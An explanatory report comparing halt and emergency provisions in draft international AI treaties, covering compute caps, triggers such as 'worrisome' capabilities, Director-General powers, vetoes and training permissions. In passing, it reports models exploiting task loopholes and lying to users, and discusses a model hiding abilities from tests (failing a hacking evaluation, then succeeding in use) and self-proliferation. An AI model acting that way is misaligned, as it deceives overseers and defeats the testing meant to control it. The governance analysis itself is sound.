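# Emergency and Halt Provisions in Draft International AI Treaties

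## The draft treaties and what a halt provision has to settle

A halt provision is a clause in an international agreement that lets some authority stop or suspend the training of advanced AI models. Training is the computation in which a model acquires its abilities, so stopping it is the most direct way to prevent a more capable model from being built. No treaty in force gives anyone this power, but since 2023 researchers and advocacy groups have published drafts that would. Most of these researchers and groups fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it.

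### The drafts, 2023 to 2025

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation came first, in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) attributes it to Tolga Bilge and describes its two limits on the size of training runs. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above the lower limit, and nobody could train models above the higher one.

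*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), published in November 2023, sets out a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in fourteen short articles. Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author, although the paper's current version names only Miotti. The draft has the form of a treaty, including the closing formalities. In the copy that Miotti's co-drafter posted online under the same title, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. But Article VI leaves its enforcement agency to later negotiation, so the treaty has no council or voting rule.

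Two policy papers followed in 2024. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan of more than seventy pages by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has a more diplomatic background. It argues for a framework convention and sketches what one might contain. Such a treaty sets broad aims and institutions first and leaves most of the hard obligations for later, as the UN did with climate change.

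The Conditional AI Safety Treaty began as a 2024 opinion piece in *Time*, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The Observatory is a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk. Two of its members and Samuel Martin wrote the full paper, the Scholefield paper already mentioned, in March 2025. The treaty is called conditional because AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, may pause development if they judge the risks unacceptable. Most of the paper reviews other people's proposals, and it ends with recommendations rather than treaty articles.

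The two most fully worked-out treaty texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Members of both houses of the US Congress had asked MIRI what legislation would help. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* introduces MIRI's answer as a starting point that may contain foolish mistakes. The treaty itself, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went online in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its articles come with commentary and notes on historical precedent. The treaty would create an agency with a conference of all parties, an Executive Council of fifteen states and an expert staff under a Director-General, and it sets out the council's voting rules. The drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. They call their numbers guesses and leave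 much to annexes they have not fully written.

Two months later, on 18 November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a second version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) opens with a report that argues for the agreement's fifteen articles, which are in an appendix. The full document is over fifty pages long. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as an "example". Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, which is nearly the opposite of the first version's answer to who decides.

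This difference in legal form limits what a reader can compare. The two MIRI drafts specify which majority approves an inspection or keeps an emergency measure in force, so a reader can debate whether it is the right one. Miotti's treaty has articles but no voting body. *A Narrow Path*, the CIGI paper and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty describe what an agreement should achieve, and Scholefield and colleagues' account of Bilge's treaty covers its limits and its laboratory. These texts can still show what their authors think should trigger a halt, but they are little help on what happens when council members disagree.

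### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

All seven documents are private work, as are the further drafts that appeared in 2026, and no state appears to have tabled treaty text with a halt clause by early December 2026. But the politics around them shifted that autumn. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose essay started it, argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Berkowitz found nobody in China who had similarly changed their mind.

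*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible agreements between rival states by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves is harder still. A power to stop another country's training run would require more of the parties than any of these.

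At the UN General Assembly later that month, Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists 22 countries as signatories, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc, the signatories want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

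Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closest to proposing a treaty. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him suggesting such a convention and saying in the same speech that it is "too late to call for a halt", given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a general moratorium, but it is less clearly a rejection of narrow emergency powers, since he also asked for mechanisms to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave.

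*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Dutch government files the resulting text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), under diplomatic statements. Testing and incident warnings would supply some of the evidence that a halt provision needs, but a pledge to share warnings does not oblige anyone to stop. Some of the drafters want much more. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot.

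### Training runs, FLOP and the difference between a cap and an order

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a computation that sets or changes them. The definition of training in MIRI's September draft is deliberately broad. It covers pre-training, the first long pass over a large body of data, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, which the draft groups as post-training. Further training of any model that predates the treaty also counts as post-training. Writing a better prompt for a finished model does not count as training because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

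Most of the drafts measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Scholefield and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law, and more capable models tend to carry more risk. Second, computation needs specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and governments can count and withhold those chips more easily than they can control a better algorithm, which can be sent by email.

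Miotti's treaty and both MIRI drafts start with a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the chip that MIRI uses as its unit, performs at most 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need about 32 years to reach the limit. A thousand chips working at an assumed 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took roughly four and five times the limit.

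Drafts can also set the same numerical limit but count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. MIRI's September draft counts either the half-precision equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading much of their work would not count toward Miotti's limit. This is presumably a drafting error, but a company's lawyers would quickly find it and could use it to avoid the limit.

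A limit of this kind is a standing cap. It permanently bans training above a fixed amount of computation and needs no new decision to apply. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is unlawful under all three treaties, whatever the resulting model is like. A halt order is a binding instruction to stop or suspend a run, or a class of runs, that would otherwise be allowed. A run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is below the cap, so once it has any approval the treaty requires, it may continue until someone with the authority tells the operator to stop. MIRI's September draft has both a cap and halt orders in a single article. Miotti's emergency response plans, by contrast, largely support the cap, since states must show that they can stop a run before or just after it crosses the threshold.

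A treaty has reason to include both a compute cap and a power to order a halt, because a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on training computation does not pause AI progress, even when it is lower than what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that can be trained within it. Miotti's treaty allows for this by having the threshold reviewed at least once a year. Between reviews, a legal run could still produce something alarming, and then only a halt order can address it.

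Scher and colleagues add that they set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training leads to particularly dangerous abilities. A low cap helps, but it bans some harmless models and cannot rule out unexpectedly dangerous abilities in a model trained under the limit. A halt order could address that danger, but only if someone notices it, decides to act and prevails over a government that may have billions invested in the run, all before the run finishes. A cap applies from the start, provided that someone can detect a breach.

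### Five questions, and a case where one goes unanswered

Anyone drafting a halt provision has to settle five things:

1. What triggers the halt? It could be a number, a test result or somebody's judgement of danger.
2. Who may order it? This matters more the vaguer the trigger is. A clerk can apply a number, but governments will care a great deal about who gets to judge "danger".
3. Which vote keeps the halt in place or lifts it, and what happens if neither side has the votes?
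4. How does a state carry the halt out, and how do the others check? An operator might switch off the chips, or might only save the half-trained model and put the chips to other work.
5. What follows if the state refuses?

A hypothetical treaty shows how much a single omission can matter. Suppose it lets a Director-General order a pause when monitoring reveals dangerous capabilities. The operator must idle its chips while inspectors watch, and a state that defies an order loses access to new chips. The state may appeal to a council of fifteen members, which decides by majority. These rules cover the trigger, authority, method and penalty, but they don't specify whether an order lapses unless the council confirms it or stands unless the council revokes it.

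A company in one member state starts a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP on a thousand H100s. At the same 40 per cent of peak, it will take about seventeen and a half days. On day 10 testers find that the unfinished model can break into other computers and copy itself onto them. The Director-General orders a pause, the company complies, and its government appeals. The council meets on day 12. Seven members vote to keep the pause, seven vote to lift it and one abstains.

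The government argues that a restriction on lawful activity needs a majority behind it, and this one has none. The Director-General replies that the order was valid when issued and no majority has lifted it. The text supports both readings. The penalty doesn't resolve the dispute, because it applies only to a state that defies an order, and the two sides disagree about whether an order still exists. The company restarts its chips that evening with its government's approval, and the model is complete about a week later. The treaty would have settled the legal question on day 12 if it had specified whether an order lapses or stands when there is no majority either way.

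## What sets off a halt: compute limits, observed capabilities and judgements of risk

The drafts give three grounds for a halt: a training run exceeds a fixed amount of computation, monitors see something alarming during a run, or expert bodies conclude that a model's risk is unacceptable.

### A fixed amount of computation

Article II of Miotti's treaty sets two compute limits. The Moratorium Threshold is a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Above the lower limit, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The text now online is a revision from September 2025, nearly two years after the original. Scholefield and colleagues gave the same lower limit six months before the revision, so that figure predates it.

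States must prohibit the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, as well as their training. Leaving aside the problem of how Miotti counts operations, anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1, which is well over the limit, would have to give it up. The MIRI drafts ban only new training, so people could keep using existing models.

MIRI's September draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its November agreement set the same three compute thresholds. They cap any training run at 10^24 FLOP, and further training of models that predate the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. States must also report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start, so that the international authority can monitor them. If a state discovers a run above the permitted limits, it must report and halt the run, which may resume only with the authority's approval.

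Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training computation instead, because regulators can measure it in advance. They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. They did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer in case the algorithms improved.

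The 10^23 limit deals with models that are already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running a model they have downloaded, but a treaty can restrict the large amount of computation needed to make large changes to it.

The 10^22 limit is meant to avoid affecting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach it, and few individuals own that many. Sixteen is also the most that the November agreement lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years at the same speed to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues write that models trained at the 10^22 scale had appeared innocuous so far, but that this could change.

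### "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours

Both MIRI drafts also allow a halt to training runs below the compute cap. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the authority can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it decides that proceeding is safe. The two texts use almost identical wording, and neither defines "worrisome".

The omission stands out because the November agreement defines twenty other terms. It defines superintelligence, for example, as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. The agreement could have tied the pause to either definition, but it uses an everyday word instead.

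The clause leaves almost everything else open too. "Indicates" suggests a low standard of evidence, perhaps as low as a single odd test result. A "class" of runs could mean every run that uses a certain method, every run by one company, or every run large enough to monitor. The authority "can" order a pause, so it has no duty to act even when the evidence is overwhelming. The pause lasts until the authority is satisfied, so a company has no stated test to pass before restarting.

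The term "behaviors" may cause the most trouble. Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially those trained to reason at length, exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. If such behaviors count as worrisome, the authority could have paused a large share of the world's advanced training in 2025. Otherwise, the term must mean something worse, and a government whose company is under investigation will want to know what it covers.

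The November commentary describes possible tests for dangerous ability in specific domains and for unexpected behaviour, as well as checks for training data that teaches a model to automate AI research. These appear in the notes to Article XIII, where test results are used to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need revising, but nothing links a particular result to a pause.

There is a reasonable case for leaving "worrisome" open-ended. Nobody can anticipate every way an AI might cause harm, as Scholefield and colleagues point out in their discussion of testing. A closed list would limit the authority's ability to respond when a model did something new. But the word also invites disputes over its meaning, and Scher and colleagues themselves defend numerical caps as a way to prevent disputes over qualitative language.

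An annex could list a few abilities that require a pause whenever testers find them, and leave everything else to the authority's discretion. This could remove some of the doubt about what triggers a pause while keeping most of the flexibility. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list that could serve as a start, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

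### A finding of unacceptable risk

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also begins with a compute threshold, but crossing it leads to scrutiny rather than a ban. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but they leave the choice of number to AI safety institutes. The institutes would also decide how to count operations, revise the threshold over time and add other measures if compute alone proved too crude.

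Every model above the threshold would face audits during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. Government testers would run evaluations and try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). They would have at least partial access to the model's inner workings, so they would not have to rely only on its answers. The institutes could also demand a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. The paper cites the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year as an example of such a level, but doesn't suggest an equivalent figure for AI.

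The treaty would also have accredited private auditors check each developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses, and governments would track the chips. The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international research laboratory. It could work only if the United States and China joined.

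The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they "determine" that it does, states should ensure that its development pauses.

These sentences set different tests. An institute may be unconvinced that a model is safe without having determined that it is dangerous. The developer would then fail the first test without meeting the condition for a pause. This would probably happen often, because testing is an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

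Their review describes both ways of closing the gap. Luca Righetti, a researcher who has written on capability tests, assumes policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene. Miotti and Wasil argued in a separate paper that developers should have to supply affirmative evidence of safety, although they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. The treaty could stop nearly all training above the threshold if developers bear the burden of proof, but it might rarely stop anything if the institutes bear it.

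The paper also does not specify which institute makes the finding. It refers to an international network but has no rule for resolving disagreements within it. For security reasons, an institute may be able to carry out the most thorough tests only on models built in its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. A government that expects to gain from a run could therefore also employ the people who judge it. China had no official institute when the paper came out in March 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The paper does not define "unacceptable", limit the length of a pause or explain how one ends.

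### One training run under each treaty

Suppose a company trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. On a thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, the run takes about 15 days. Halfway through, the model can already find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them without help.

The run uses half the compute that Miotti's treaty allows, so the cap does not stop it. It is five hundred times the lower threshold, and the company must already have shown that it follows the required safeguards. Article II also bans "highly dangerous" AI of any size and requires states to report suspected cases to the UN Security Council. A government must stop the run if it accepts that the model is highly dangerous, but the treaty names nobody who can overrule a government that disagrees.

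Because the run is well above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI drafts let the authority request a copy of the half-trained model, test it and order a pause. But the drafts set no testing schedule. If the authority doesn't ask for a copy until the end of the run, the company will have finished training before anyone outside it learns of the problem.

The result changes if the company uses the same amount of computation to improve a model that predates the treaty. The limit for such models is 10^23 FLOP, and this run would reach it on the third day, four days before testers could have seen the dangerous skill. The limit prevents the danger, although it would have stopped a harmless run on the same day.

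Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whether the run is halted depends on choices that the institutes have yet to make. If they set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, the run will not be audited. If they set it at 10^23, they can test the model, but only a well-timed audit will find the skill at the halfway point. They must then decide whether the risk is unacceptable. The company will probably argue that, before release, it can train the model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, and an institute could accept that and let the run continue.

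### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Estimates differ widely on how fast better algorithms and data weaken a compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the same estimate implies that if a model needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, developers could have matched it with about 1,000 in 2024.

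The threefold figure may be much too low. It covers only models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of their training. Aaron Scher, whose name comes first on the November agreement, returned to the question five weeks after its publication in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, Scher took the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them and fitted a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year. An average that weighted the levels by Scher's own judgement gave a 60-fold fall. For the next year, Scher expected something like 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

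Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as poor. Trend lines like Scher's are often fitted to only a handful of models. Developers also tune their models for benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

The table shows what three of these rates would do to MIRI's limits if nobody revised them and progress continued at a steady pace.

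| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a run at the 10^24 limit could match DeepSeek-V3 | Time until a model that needs 10^24 FLOP needs only 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (cited by Scher and colleagues) | 12 months | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 6 months | 2 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's higher estimate) | 3 months | just over 13 months |

The right-hand column is more serious because neither MIRI draft requires anyone to report a run below 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could complete a run of nearly that size in about a week. On these estimates, what the middle column describes has already happened. Sixteen months passed between August 2025 and December 2026, so even at the threefold rate, a run at the limit could now match a model that would have needed more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. A treaty signed today with the 2025 numbers would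 begin without the buffer its drafters wanted. Scher and colleagues expected something like this and say that the parties can change the thresholds during negotiations.

A compute cap might itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most gains appear only when developers scale up, a treaty that stops them from scaling up also prevents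 many of those gains.

Relying on this would be risky because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated from there to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is probably the reason. A cap on computation does not stop developers from improving their data.

Distillation, in which a developer gets better data by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may be a loophole. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation to train. The MIRI drafts count the computation that changes a model's parameters, so on a plain reading, the computation the large model uses to produce its outputs would not count toward the small model's total. The November agreement might still restrict distillation,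 because it allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues' main answer is to restrict research on more efficient training as well. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous and the treaty would have to monitor those too. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress, and another discovery like it might come with little warning.

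The drafts also let the parties lower the limits, but a yearly review like Miotti's may be too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At Scher's 60-fold annual rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every two months, so each two-monthly review would have to halve the limit to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

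In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments that wait can still adopt a lower limit, but they can't make developers forget what they have learned. If a single consumer chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, a compute limit would probably stop working altogether. Barnett, who also co-wrote the November agreement, adds that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which uses computation that a training limit doesn't count.

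### Why a capability test may come too late

Testing the model directly avoids the ageing problem, since a skill can be dangerous however little computation produced it. But testers can find the skill only once the model has it. In the example above, the half-trained model could already attack software when the authority ordered a pause. The pause would prevent a more capable version, but the company would still have a copy of the existing one.

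Even if that copy were deleted, other states could not be sure that no more existed. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, the parties to a treaty would have to monitor small clusters everywhere as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone trains such a model, and they rely mainly on a low cap to achieve that.

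Tests can also miss a capability that a model has. Scholefield and colleagues say that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could make an old model much better at some tasks. If a test on day 7 finds no dangerous capability, that may only mean that the testers' prompts failed to reveal it.

The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test. "Situational awareness", roughly a model's grasp of what it is and what situation it is in, appears on the same list of dangerous capabilities as cyberattack and self-proliferation. A model with enough of it might fail a hacking test and then succeed at the same task in ordinary use. Monitoring would then detect no danger, and a halt that depends on monitoring would never begin. Scher and colleagues describe lying by 2025 models, which is a good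 reason not to take models' answers at face value, though it doesn't prove that models hide their abilities in this way.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would partly address this problem by letting testers examine a model's internals and having other auditors examine the company. How much this would help is uncertain, because researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's abilities from its parameters. A compute cap avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

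Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology correctly and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

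A trial like that would be far more convincing than a quiz, but recruiting participants and running it would presumably take months, while the training run in the example takes 15 days. The "worrisome" clause allows for this delay because the authority may order a pause on a mere indication and investigate afterwards. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires a finding first. Unless its drafters add a temporary pause while the institutes gather evidence, the company could finish the model long before the institutes reach a conclusion.

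## Who can stop training before governments vote

The training run in the last example takes 15 days, and governments often need longer to arrange a meeting. Both MIRI drafts therefore include powers that take effect without a prior vote. Most belong to the technical body (the expert staff that runs the treaty's controls) or its Director-General, and others belong to individual states.

### The Director-General's thirty-day power

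Under Article III of both drafts, the technical body normally proposes changes to the technical rules. When "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may put a change into effect immediately. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Executive Council's approval. This power covers compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. Neither draft defines "security risk" or requires the Director-General to give reasons.

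Lowering a compute threshold is the most direct way to stop training. Suppose researchers publish a training method that needs much less compute, and the Director-General responds by lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. States may not permit any run above the cap, so a company that has already used 2 × 10^23 FLOP on a run would have to stop. The company would probably object that its run was lawful when it began. Neither draft specifies whether a new limit applies to runs already under way, but the emergency power would be of little use if it exempted them.

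A change to the cluster size would work far more slowly. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible replacement for the limit of 16. When the agreement first takes effect, states have 120 days to find larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Neither draft sets a shorter deadline for emergency changes. If states again took 120 days, the change would expire three months before they finished.

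The Director-General could also bring a new training method under the research restrictions on the day someone discovers it. If the technical body classed the method as banned, nobody could lawfully publish or teach it. But if the council did not extend the change, the discoverer could publish on day 31. The Director-General may not remove a technique from the November agreement's approved list in an emergency, even though removal would stop every monitored run that uses the technique.

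Article III covers "changes" of any kind, so read literally, it also lets the Director-General raise a limit. A Director-General might argue that governments urgently need a stronger model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, in about 29 days. The model would still exist after the permission lapsed. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since they present their agreement as resistant to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. Allowing only changes that make the rules stricter would fix the problem.

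A Director-General is also free to issue a nearly identical change when the first one expires. The council could recall the Director-General, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about a number.

### Whether a veto can cancel an emergency change

In the November agreement, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could overturn a decision alone. The text leaves unclear whether a member can cancel an emergency change during its thirty days or must wait until they end.

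The argument for an immediate veto starts with the general rule in Article III, which has no exception for emergencies. The Director-General heads the technical body, so an emergency change appears to be one of that body's decisions. Article XIV also lets the council veto changes to technical definitions. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues praise the technical body's ability to act quickly but add that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". MIRI's 2026 summary provides weaker evidence. It describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which suggests that some could end sooner.

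The argument for thirty protected days rests on the emergency clause, under which changes "remain in effect for thirty days", without qualification. The veto appears only in the next sentence, which deals with what happens afterwards. Lawyers often let a specific rule prevail over a general one, which also supports this reading. If a member could cancel a change on its first day, the thirty days would protect only changes that neither power opposed. The commentary on Article XIV fits this reading too, since it describes technical changes as rapid and "subject to slower review".

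Suppose an American company is on day 7 of the 15-day run when the Director-General lowers the cap to 10^23 FLOP. The company has already used about 2.4 × 10^23, so it must stop. If the United States can veto the change at once, the company restarts on day 8 and finishes about a day late. If no veto can take effect for thirty days, the company can't restart before day 37, and the technical body has a month to test the half-trained model and show both governments what it finds.

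An immediate veto seems the more likely intention, mainly because the commentary is so clear. But the commentary is not part of the agreement, and this reading would leave the Director-General unable to hold back either of the two countries where most advanced development takes place. A single sentence in Article III could resolve the ambiguity. The September draft has a milder version of the problem. It gives no single state a veto, but does not specify whether a majority of the council could reject a change before its thirty days are up.

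### A pause with no expiry date

A pause over "worrisome" capabilities has no thirty-day limit. It lasts until the technical body is satisfied, and the council never has to approve it.

It is sensible for a halt order to have no fixed end date, because a dangerous model does not become safer after a month and a company that knew when the order would expire could wait it out. Careful tests may also take longer than thirty days.

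A pause on a whole class of runs can have almost the same effect as a lower threshold. To stop all training above 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General could lower the cap, but the change would need the council's approval after thirty days. Alternatively, the technical body could find something worrisome in one run of that size and pause all the others for as long as it thought necessary. A Director-General who expected to lose the council's vote would have good reason to prefer the pause.

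In the November agreement, the veto is the main check on the power to pause training. The United States or China could cancel a pause that affected its own companies. A company in Brazil would depend on its government to raise a dispute, which would go to a council of the United States and China.

The September draft is vaguer about who can order a pause. It gives the power to the treaty's whole agency, which includes both the council and the staff. The staff are the natural choice because they do the monitoring, and MIRI's commentary on Article III describes a structure that gives them significant power. But the council approves the staff's recommendations, so a government could argue that a pause is only a recommendation until the council agrees to it. The November agreement removes this doubt by naming the technical body.

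The technical body presumably can't pause a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, because the monitoring threshold is 10^22. The Director-General could lower the threshold to 10^21 as an emergency change, and the technical body could then order a pause. But the threshold returns to 10^22 after thirty days unless the council approves the change. If it does return, the technical body could point out that its order lasts until it considers the run safe, and the company could reply that the body no longer has authority over a run of that size.

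A clause in Article VII can force a shutdown without any sign of danger. If the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must power them off, and inspectors or some other approved method must confirm that they stay off. This could stop existing AI services as well as training, since both may run on the same chips. Such shutdowns could be frequent, because Scher and colleagues describe verification research as nascent and expect that, until the technology matures, chips will have to be either monitored continuously on site or kept off.

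### A state that discovers an unlawful run

A national government can usually stop a company on its own territory faster than an international body can, because it already has police and courts. Both drafts rely on this by requiring a state that discovers a run above "the designated thresholds" to report and halt it without waiting for an order. Approval to resume comes from the agency in the September draft and from the technical body in the November draft.

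The phrase "designated thresholds" probably includes the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP as well as the caps. Approval to resume makes most sense for a run that broke the rules only because nobody had reported it. If a company secretly started a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, its government would stop it, report it and ask for permission to resume it. Approval is harder to explain for a run above 10^24 FLOP, because the treaty prohibits runs of that size. The September draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council to exempt such a run from the cap, yet the resumption clause mentions only the agency's approval. A government could try to use the clause to avoid the vote.

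The clause also doesn't specify where the run has to be. The November agreement adds that a state may discover a run "through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", and those efforts include satellites and signals intelligence aimed at other countries. Taken literally, the clause would require the United States to halt an unlawful run in another country if American satellites revealed it. The drafters almost certainly didn't mean this, since other articles deal with suspected violations abroad through inspections and dispute procedures. Adding "within its jurisdiction" would prevent the misreading.

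A government's duty to halt unlawful training begins only when it discovers the training, so a government that would rather not know about a run has an incentive not to look for it. It still has a duty not to permit such training. The duty to halt also has no deadline, although a state must acknowledge another state's complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If a halt took a week, nearly half of a 15-day run could go ahead.

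### Permission to start a monitored run

The two drafts differ most on whether a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission before it begins. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the September draft, treats a lack of response as consent, while the November agreement requires written consent from two governments' inspectors.

| | September 2025 draft treaty | November 2025 draft agreement |
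|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The agency | An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the training facility |
| No response | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer | The run can't start |
| Limit on delay | None | None |
| Appeal against delay | To the Director-General or the Executive Council | None in the article |
| Permitted techniques | No approved list | Only those on the technical body's list |
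| Who receives the details | The agency, which shares them only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

The September rule favours the company less than it first appears to. The initial wait is twice as long as the 15-day run in the example, and the agency can extend it as often as it likes, so it could block a run indefinitely without refusing it. MIRI's commentary describes the system as "reporting but not approval", which is hard to reconcile with the article, because counting silence as approval implies that approval is necessary. The agency may also deny a run if the state doesn't give the agency's staff enough access to the training data. The draft lists no other ground for refusal, so a government could argue that no other ground is valid.

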